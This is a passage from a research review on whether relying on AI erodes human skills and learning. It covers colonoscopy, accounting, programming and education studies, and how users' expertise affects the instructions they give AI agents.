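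Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the change more charitably, as "skill reallocation", in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors with reliable AI may spend less effort on spotting adenomas and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about a growth. They write that the Polish study shows this already happening, but Budzyń and colleagues did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In a reply to the letters, three of the study's researchers more modestly describe the study as "hypothesis-generating".

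### Studies in Japan, Norway and the United States

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at a single Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. There were 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Half of the examination rooms had AI, and the doctors worked in both kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection with a cumulative sum, a running total that rises when doctors do better than a benchmark and falls when they do worse. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had begun with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and those who had begun below 25% showed no significant change.

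Gradual decline is much easier to detect over three years than over three months. But these doctors were also gaining experience, which could have hidden a small loss of skill. The study had no group of doctors who never used AI to show how much these doctors would have improved without it. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, calls the result "reassuring" but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

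In an exchange of letters in February 2026, Henry and East (2026) pointed out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the Japanese doctors had found serious disease more often without AI than with it. The rate for high-grade adenomas, which are closest to becoming cancer, was 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. For invasive cancers, it was 1.8% without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answered that the numbers were small, that the cancers averaged 20.6 mm across and so were unlikely to be overlooked, and that the two groups of patients had probably differed in ways the matching did not account for.

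The counts in the reply weaken the complaint further. Doctors found 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it. Each group had 2,356 patients, so 79 would be 3.4% of patients, not 4.6%, and the percentages are probably shares of the growths found. AI leads doctors to find more small growths, which lowers the share that are serious even if doctors miss nothing. The difference in cancers, 31 without AI and 16 with it, is harder to dismiss (p ≈ 0.03 if counted by patient). But it concerns the effect of AI while doctors are using it, and finding more cancers without AI does not show a loss of skill.

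The most direct test of what happens when AI is taken away is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). In it, 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori was also senior author on the Polish study. Six of the doctors were experienced, meaning they had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. Those six found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three did better at the end than at the beginning and three did worse.

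The experienced doctors' detection rate fell by 1.1 points between the before and after periods. The 95% interval, calculated as for the Polish study, runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 2.7. A fall as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely for this group, though a fall of two or three points would fit the data quite well. Pedersen and colleagues also used a different measure from the Polish study. They counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, whether or not they were adenomas, and would have missed any decline in the detection of smaller ones.

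The null result may have occurred because AI gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable benefit. People have little reason to rely on a tool that doesn't help them, and some of these doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation, that the effect may be temporary. They measured performance after AI was withdrawn, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on alternate days. The Japanese results count against this, since those doctors also moved between rooms with and without AI for three years and their performance did not decline.

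*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a far larger study, which covered over 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US military veterans. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 randomly selected sites that received AI devices, and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites without them. The gain relative to the control sites was about 4.9 percentage points. This is good evidence that having AI available helps, and the study had the comparison group that the Polish study lacked. But it doesn't show how the doctors would perform if the devices were removed.

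Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced doctors is unlikely, though a smaller lapse of attention on days without AI remains possible. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with and without AI in a random order. Testing the doctors on the same recorded examinations each time would also prevent differences between patients from affecting the results.

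### The accountants who had to relearn their work

Colonoscopy AI helps with one part of a task that the doctor still performs. Deskilling should be easier to find where software has taken over the whole task for years, as happened at a Finnish firm that did other companies' accounts. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first described the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) analysed it at greater length.

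The firm's accountants used a specialised program to handle fixed assets such as machinery and buildings. The work is difficult in Finland because a company may write off an asset at one rate in its accounts and at another for tax, and the differences build up over the years. Accountants entered the details of each asset, and the program calculated the depreciation and filled in the tax forms. The program was rule-based software, not AI, as Rinta-Kahila stresses in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*. In 2015, managers replaced it with a general accounting system that left accountants to do most of this work by hand. The firm had by then used the program for over a decade according to the 2018 paper, or for seven years according to the 2023 one.

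The accountants then found that they did not know how to calculate and report some depreciation. They also did not know everything the old program had been doing. When choosing the new system, the firm had turned down the function that allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax figures, because it considered this a "luxury feature". For two years, nobody allocated them. The firm realised that it had lost the expertise only when a client found errors in its reports, and it had to pay the old program's supplier to correct them.

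The accountants did relearn the work, but slowly and while clients were depending on the results. They studied the regulations, copied the old program's tax forms into spreadsheets to work out its logic, and wrote manuals for one another. The firm sent them on courses and bought advice on the hardest cases.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle that begins with a sensible decision. A firm can cope with difficult work by maintaining its accountants' expertise, which is slow, or by buying software, which helps immediately. Once the software has removed the difficulty, the firm is under less pressure to maintain the expertise. Systems theorists call this pattern "shifting the burden". Similarly, a tired person who drinks coffee can put off sleeping properly and then needs more coffee.

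At the accounting firm, the program almost never made a mistake, so the accountants became complacent and stopped following what it did. They got little out of seminars on changes in tax law, because they knew the supplier would update the program. They also stopped checking the finished reports. This made them less able to manage without the program, and so more reliant on it. Managers saw no reason to step in, because the reports were still correct. This is close to what Bainbridge predicted for process plants, and it adds an organisational side to the previous section's point that each skipped check can make the next one less worthwhile. This cycle can continue unnoticed for years, and at this firm it came to light only when the software was removed.

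The case is weaker evidence of lost skill than it looks because it relies on what people remembered. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, but nobody had tested the accountants' skill before the program arrived or after it left. For the 2018 paper, the researchers found only three people who had used both systems, and one of them had never done the work by hand, so could not have lost that skill. The firm also chose a poor replacement, which caused some of the trouble, although it might have chosen better if someone had still understood what the old program did.

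It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI. A language model makes more mistakes than a well-tested tax program, which should keep its users more alert. But the accountants' manager still wanted the work automated after what had happened, because profit margins in outsourced accounting are thin. Firms under similar pressure may well make the same choice with a less reliable tool.

### Radiology, programming and other expert work

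Outside colonoscopy, there is little direct evidence on whether using AI erodes skills people already have. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish colonoscopy study.

In radiology, Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected support from a computer. Expecting help can change how hard someone looks within a single session, so this is better evidence of complacency than of lost skill. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) concerns specialists who plan radiation treatment with an AI tool. During a workshop, the researchers had a couple of them make a plan from scratch without it, and took the result as a "vivid example of deskilling". The exercise was informal, with very few participants and no earlier test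 for comparison, so it can only illustrate deskilling.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (June 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* is an international survey of how lung specialists see the same risk. These surveys measure concern, and people are not necessarily good judges of their own decline, as with the accountants who hadn't noticed theirs.

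Scientific American overstated the evidence when it wrote in a subheading that reliance on AI "degrades the abilities of physicians and software engineers". For physicians, the article relies on the Polish study and omits the Norwegian trial, which had come out two weeks earlier. For software engineers, it relies on a randomised trial in which 52 engineers did an unfamiliar coding task with or without AI and then took a quiz on it. That trial tested whether they had learned something new, so it cannot show whether an experienced programmer loses the ability to write or debug code after a year of leaving the work to an agent.

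## Do people learn less when AI does the work?

People often learn less when AI does the work, but in several experiments people who used AI learned as much as those who didn't, and in some they learned more. Much seems to depend on whether learners keep doing the thinking themselves.

### Why effort can be part of learning

Psychologists distinguish performance, how well someone does while practising, from learning, the change that remains later and in new conditions, because a student who copies the solution to an equation hands in the same answer as one who works it out. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses this distinction to review research on AI and learning. Psychologists call recalling a rule, tracking one's own progress and correcting mistakes "desirable difficulties" because they make practice feel harder but often make learning last longer.

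To find the fault in a program that crashes, a programmer has to work out what the program should have done, compare that with what it did, and think of a reason for the difference. If an AI tool gives her a corrected program, she finishes sooner and with better code, but she skips the work that would have taught her to fix similar faults later.

Difficulty does not always help, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. Students who received only reflection questions often did not act on them. The odds that a student would revise their work were about three times as high when the feedback told them what to change. Students can revise without learning, but a beginner who does not know how to proceed is probably not learning much either.

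### Programmers learning a new library

The trial of software engineers that Scientific American cited directly tested this idea. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone received written instructions and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

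Programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, against 67% for those who had not. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 of the quiz's 27 points, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people), and chance would rarely produce one that large (p = 0.01). But with 26 people in each group, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, so the true effect could be small or very large.

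The programmers did not gain much in return. Those with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing their questions. However, all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI ran out of time on the second.

Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors, and those with AI into one. Some errors were just mistyped names, but others were hard to fix without understanding how Trio works. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging, as one would expect if people learn to debug by debugging. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is only suggestive. They also noticed that programmers who retyped the assistant's code scored no better than those who pasted it, which suggests that extra work does not help if it involves no extra thought.

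Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the programmers with AI into six patterns of use.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
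| Left all the code to AI | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left the code to AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had AI fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged 33%. This gap doesn't establish that asking for explanations prevents the harm, because the programmers chose their own pattern of use. Someone who already half understands a topic can ask a good question about it and will also do better on a quiz, while someone who is lost may have little choice but to keep asking the assistant to fix things. The comparison between the two randomised groups is much stronger evidence, because random assignment makes them similar in everything except the tool.

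The groups are also very small. Quiz scores had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so an average over four people has a standard error of about 10 points, and an average over two people about 15. The table is a good source of hypotheses but not a reliable basis for ranking the six patterns.

The programmers received a flat fee and instructions to finish as fast as they could. These conditions resemble a tight deadline, but not a job where they would need Trio again the following week.

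### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the United States online for three larger experiments, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. The first two experiments used fractions and the third used reading comprehension, and each took about 13 to 15 minutes. Participants solved a series of problems with or without an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers had given the assistant the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the correct answer. They then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone.

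Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers were not penalised and pay did not depend on score, so the researchers treated skipping as giving up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: had AI earlier | Solved alone: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
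| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped significantly more problems in the first and third. In the second experiment, which was the largest, the difference in skipping could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The evidence that AI makes people give up is therefore less consistent than the evidence that they do worse.

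The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with AI could reach that threshold by copying answers. The group with AI shrank from 191 to 185, and the group without it from 163 to 120. Weak participants therefore stayed in the first group but dropped out of the second. For the second experiment, the researchers screened participants with a pretest before anyone had AI, and the gap in solved problems was 6 points, compared with 17 in the first experiment.

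In each experiment, about half of the gap arose because people who had used AI skipped more problems, and the rest because they gave more wrong answers. Lack of practice could explain some of the wrong answers, because the people without AI had just solved similar problems themselves. But it doesn't explain the results as well for people in the second experiment who had mainly asked the AI for answers. Their solve rate was 11 points lower than on their own pretest, while the rate in the group without AI barely changed. People are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so this group was probably making less effort.

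Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem ought to take, so working alone feels like more work. Annoyance at losing the assistant could have the same effect. Either would resemble the lapse of attention that may explain the Polish colonoscopy results, and either might wear off within the hour. The researchers tested people only immediately after removing the AI, so they cannot tell how long the effect lasts.

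### Answers or hints

After the second experiment, participants with AI reported how they had used it. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, which was similar to the results of people who never had AI.

The remaining 12% reported not using the assistant, and they solved 89% of the problems. Since they didn't use it, their lead over the group without AI probably reflects the kind of people who turn down help. The people who asked for hints may have been unusual in a similar way. The pretest showed no significant differences between these groups, but it had only three easy problems, which are a crude measure of ability and an even worse measure of determination.

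An earlier trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), avoided this problem by randomly assigning the type of help given to nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One group practised with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, a second with a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, and a third with only textbooks and other traditional resources.

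During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot earned grades 48% higher than students who had textbooks but no AI, and those with the hint-giving version earned grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the textbook group. The hint-giving version largely prevented this harm, but its users did no better than the textbook group. Practice grades were therefore a poor measure of how much either AI group had learned.

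The two versions differed in more than hints. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only 51% of the time, and students copied its mistakes without understanding them. Some of the harm may have come from these errors rather than from a lack of practice. But people also did worse after using Liu and colleagues' assistant, which had the right answers, so errors cannot be the whole explanation.

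Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six experiments, including the Turkish one, in which researchers randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same AI tool. In four, learners steered towards doing more of the thinking later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher. In the other two, the steering made no clear difference. One of those two used written guidance, which led fewer students to paste in whole questions but did not improve their exam results. Together, these experiments are better evidence than any comparison of habits people chose for themselves. They suggest that the type of help matters, though telling people to use AI well may not be enough.

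Increasing the penalty for using help is another way to keep people thinking. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave 124 people puzzles that involved ordering six objects using five clues. Some could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object in return for losing a fraction of a point, and the researchers randomly varied this penalty. Over the experiment, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with a high penalty and 1.32 for those with a low penalty.

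This order is only weak evidence that easy help gets in the way of learning. The difference between cheap help and none passes only a lenient statistical test, and the groups were equally accurate at the end. The cheap-help group was slower, at 112 seconds per puzzle against 92 for the group without AI. Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they worked on a puzzle for longer before asking for help, though again people chose how long to try. Once the researchers took this time into account, the number of requests mattered little.

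### Experiments in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes also ran their own experiment, with the opposite result to the programming trial. In spring 2025, 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. The researchers randomly chose which students could use AI, then tested everyone without it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though that gain is less certain (p = 0.07).

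Cheating may account for part of the first result. Students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test, and the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations when those who admitted doing so are excluded. Nobody broke the rules on the second test a week later, so cheating did not distort that result, though it is less precise.

Most of the students who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. About 9%, probably only six or seven people, had it do the work for them. Graders rated that group's first essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, when they had to write alone, their essays were no better than anyone else's.

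One possible reason the students gained and the programmers lost is that the students were trying to learn, and earned lottery tickets for correct answers, while the programmers were trying to finish their task. Another is that the tests measured different things. A student can get most of what a factual test requires from a good explanation of carbon capture, but a programmer gets little practice at debugging from reading a good explanation of it.

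Time probably mattered too. Students with and without AI both spent about 33 minutes on the assignment, and those with AI used a little more of it for reading and searching and a little less for writing. Contractor and Reyes explain their result with a model in which AI has two opposing effects: as a tutor it makes effort more productive, but as a ghostwriter it gives the student less reason to make any. A simplified version is

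amount learned = effort × amount learned per unit of effort.

If AI explanations increase how much students learn per unit of effort by 25%, students need to keep up at least 80% of their former effort to learn as much as before. Students who had to stay for a fixed session could easily do that, but students at home may not, because they can stop as soon as the essay is done. The researchers warn against concluding that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

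Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, also found no harm after they removed the AI. They asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and propose a solution in an email to their boss, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1. AI raised the quality of the emails by 1.24 standard deviations among less educated participants and 0.83 among more educated ones. In follow-up questions without AI, less educated participants who had used it still scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. For more educated participants, the difference was 0.07 and could easily be due to chance.

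This suggests that people who get help from AI understand at least some of what they submit. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the questions came immediately afterwards and concerned the same business problem. The gain came entirely from a question about the problem's root cause, and the assistant might already have told participants the cause. Cruces and colleagues therefore call the effect "carry over" rather than learning. To test for learning, they would have had to set a new problem.

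Tools that teachers design for their own courses have produced some of the better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies of AI and learning. That average combines purpose-built tutors with ordinary chatbots, so it is a poor guide to what happens when a student turns to a chatbot just before a deadline. But it does rule out the simple claim that using AI is bad for learning.

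### Why usage data cannot settle the question

Fan explains why AI companies' records of millions of conversations are not better evidence than experiments on a few hundred people. The records show what someone asked for and what the AI produced, but not how well that person could do the task without AI, either before or afterwards.

According to Fan, Anthropic classified about 47% of some 575,000 student conversations as direct requests with minimal engagement. This figure does not measure how much the students learned, because the conversations do not show what they did afterwards. If two students ask a chatbot to solve the same ten equations, one might cover up the solutions and work through them again on paper, while the other just submits them. Most of the data also come from skilled work, in which many users already know how to do what they are delegating. An accountant who asks for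 a routine formula, for example, does not miss a chance to learn it.

Researchers get better evidence when they link records of AI use to exam results. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months and compared students who took up AI at different times. With AI, students scored 18% higher on homework and finished it 30% faster, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Contractor and Reyes note that the loss was mostly among the students who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but spent as long on homework as those without it did just as well in exams.

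The simple formula predicts this. If time is a fair measure of effort, a student who spends 30% less time has to learn 43% more per minute to learn the same amount. But the students chose when to start using AI. Losing interest in school may lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse in exams, so the study probably overstates the harm somewhat.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so inferred it from practice habits, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. Among users who had not reached the finals of two major contests that ban AI, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or 6% of the average gain. The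 link was not significant among finalists.

Yao suggests that the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, filter out people who let it replace their practice. This is plausible, but the whole argument assumes that the practice habits indicate AI use. Programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve, and the change in habits did not closely coincide with the release of either ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant.

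### Short sessions and older models

Most of the experiments gave people AI for less time than a lunch break.

| Experiment | AI system | Time with AI | Last test without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | GPT-4 | Practice sessions | Later exam |
| Shen and Tamkin | GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | Same session |
| Contractor and Reyes | Mostly GPT-4o | Up to 35 minutes | One week later |
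| Cruces and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | About 9 or 10 minutes | Same session |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Under 15 minutes | Same session |
| Wu and colleagues | Simulated, always right | 20 minutes | Same session |

All of these AI systems are well behind the best available in late 2026. A current model would make far fewer mistakes than the chatbot in the Turkish trial, so students would copy fewer wrong methods. But it would make little difference to the fraction and puzzle experiments, because the help was already correct. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4.

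An agent changes a programmer's work more than a more accurate chatbot does. The programmers in the Trio experiment had to decide what to ask and put the code in the right place, but an agent can do both. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect people to learn even less with agents. That is a reasonable guess, but a better model also gives better explanations, which would help anyone who reads them.

Evidence over longer periods is scarce and mixed. Fan cites a trial by Barcaui in which 120 students studied with or without a chatbot. In a surprise test 45 days later, those who had used it without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues with practising patent lawyers, who then did a task without AI. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more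 of them did well and more did badly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster but took the place of learning for others.

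## How does dependence affect the instructions people give to AI?

People who know little about a task tend to leave out information an AI system needs, and the system often proceeds without it. This suggests that someone who loses a skill by relying on AI will also give it worse instructions, but nobody appears to have tested this directly. Records of long-term users don't show a general decline in how well they write requests.

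### How people reach common ground

Common ground is what two parties to a task both know and know they share. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how people build it in conversation, with one person presenting something and the other giving evidence of having understood it. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan did not succeed in asking his question until Barbara had cleared up the part she was unsure of.

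People in conversation look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod or a fitting reply, and stop looking when they both believe they understand each other well enough for their purpose. They also try to keep their joint effort low. A speaker often says something incomplete because letting the listener ask is quicker than working out a perfect sentence.

That habit works badly with an AI that rarely requests clarification. In records of real conversations, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) found that people were three times as likely as language models to clarify something, and sixteen times as likely to make a follow-up request. Some newer agents do pause for clarification, as Claude Code did on complex tasks. Between people, a fitting reply is good evidence of understanding, but a language model nearly always produces one, so an agent that starts opening invoices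 seems to have understood the request even if it is opening the wrong ones.

### What an agent needs to know

Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, apply this theory to AI agents. They use "common ground" to mean that the person and the agent work from the same assumptions, without suggesting that the agent understands as a person does. They say a user has to tell the agent the goal, which preferences to respect and, after a mistake, what to do differently next time.

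An agent that mistakes a business trip for a holiday may book scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting. An agent with the right goal can still violate a user's preference, for example by putting confidential data in a shared document. Feedback can also lead to new errors. A user who reports that a program mishandles names with special characters may get back a version that handles the names but no longer sorts the orders properly.

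Bansal and colleagues note that formal planning languages make people state a goal precisely. Ordinary language is much easier to use, but it lets people leave gaps without noticing.

### Two people pay the same invoices

Suppose a firm's accounts system lists 40 supplier invoices that have gone unpaid for more than 30 days. Six are not yet due because the suppliers have agreed to wait 60 days. Three are for goods that arrived damaged, and the purchasing department is disputing them by email. Two are duplicates, under new invoice numbers, of bills the firm has already paid. The firm should pay only the other 29.

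A newcomer tells an agent to pay all overdue supplier invoices, and it pays 40. Someone who has done the job for years tells it to follow each supplier's agreed terms, leave out any invoices that purchasing has disputed, and check for invoices the firm has already paid under another invoice number. If the agent follows these instructions, it pays 29.

| What the newcomer leaves out | Resulting error | Would a clarifying question catch it? |
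|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | The firm pays two bills twice | Probably: the agent can see the matching amounts, and the newcomer can compare the bills |
| Agreed terms | The firm pays six bills early | Perhaps: "overdue" is ambiguous, but the newcomer may wrongly answer "30 days" |
| Disputed bills | The firm pays for three damaged deliveries | Probably not: the accounts system shows no dispute, and the newcomer doesn't know of one |

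Paying a bill early usually costs little, but paying for damaged goods makes it harder to get a refund. The omission about damaged goods is therefore one of the more expensive ones, and it is also the one that asking a question is least likely to reveal.

A question helps only if the agent has a reason to ask it and the user can answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) applies similar tests, relevance and answerability, to agents that write software. Its specially trained model matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. If the agent in the invoice case asked whether there was anything it should not pay, the newcomer would confidently say no. It would do better to ask who keeps track of disputes, because that would send the newcomer to purchasing.

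*Is That Clear?* (2026) suggests that answering an AI system's clarifying questions can also make people feel that it has understood them, and so check its answer less. A newcomer who has just told an agent what "overdue" means might well assume that it now has all the information it needs.

The two users also differ in the feedback they can give the agent afterwards. If it misses a duplicate, the experienced person may notice that one supplier's total looks too high and tell the agent to compare amounts and dates next time. The newcomer sees 40 successful payments and doesn't know that anything needs correcting.

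A short instruction can still be a good one. "Pay the overdue ones" would be enough for a colleague who already knew about the disputes.

### When instructions leave something out

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of omissions like these on 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio. Each task had a complete set of instructions and six other versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either vague or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), which made 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and kept to all the constraints in the complete instructions.

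| Instructions | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Succeeded | Estimated gain in success if someone had answered the agents' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 points |

Agents that weren't told the goal rarely finished the task, which a user would soon notice. Agents that weren't told the constraints finished about as often as those with complete instructions, but broke the constraints nearly every time. The newcomer's agent also breaks a constraint it wasn't told about when it pays the disputed bills.

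The success rate was zero partly because of how the study was designed. Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools that could break the rules, and scored the agents against rules that the instructions no longer mentioned. In ordinary work, many of the rules people forget to mention would not affect the task. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how often real instructions fail, but the contrast between unfinished work and finished work that breaks a rule is informative.

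Nobody replied to the agents' questions during the runs, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of replies by assuming that any question would have led the user to supply all the missing information. Even then, the gain for missing constraints was small, because agents rarely asked about them. The assumption is also generous, since the newcomer in the invoice example could not have supplied the missing facts. *LHAW* (2026) reports that agents did not recover their full performance even when a simulated user could clear up the ambiguity. Their questions were often badly put. GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%.

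People often leave out such information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes long reports. They examined 203 questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final version added information missing from the original. Of those 176 originals, 45% lacked a limit on scope, such as a period or population, 37% lacked a technical term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. But the study covered only reworded questions, so the figures don't show how often a typical first question is incomplete.

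The researchers then removed the same kinds of detail from test questions and gave both versions to three research agents. Without the scope or the technical terms, the reports usually covered less of what the complete question required, and the agents mostly did not indicate that anything was missing. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited sources supported the claims about as well as they did with the complete questions. Checking the references would therefore probably not reveal that a report had answered a different question.

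A medical experiment shows how much people can fail to tell a chatbot about information they have in front of them. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about a patient and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. Given the full scenarios, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. When participants described the problem themselves, the chatbots named one in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Participants using chatbots listed one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the group without a chatbot.

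The first drop, of about 26 points, happened before anyone had to judge the chatbot's advice. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The participants presumably did not know which details a doctor would want. Part of the drop also came from the chatbots misinterpreting messages. Newer models may respond with better questions than GPT-4o and the others used in this experiment.

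### Expertise and success with coding agents

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. A model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at that task. So a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language counted as a beginner, while an accountant who had never programmed but specified exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counted as an expert.

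Among sessions of similar kinds and estimated value, novices reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if it achieved what the user wanted and contained firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code produced in 19% of them, and everyone else in 5% to 7%. Training in software seemed to matter less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

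Experts also got more work from each instruction. A typical prompt led to about 12 actions in an expert's session and five in a novice's. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the model and the user's occupation, each step up the five-point scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from the bottom of the scale to the top.

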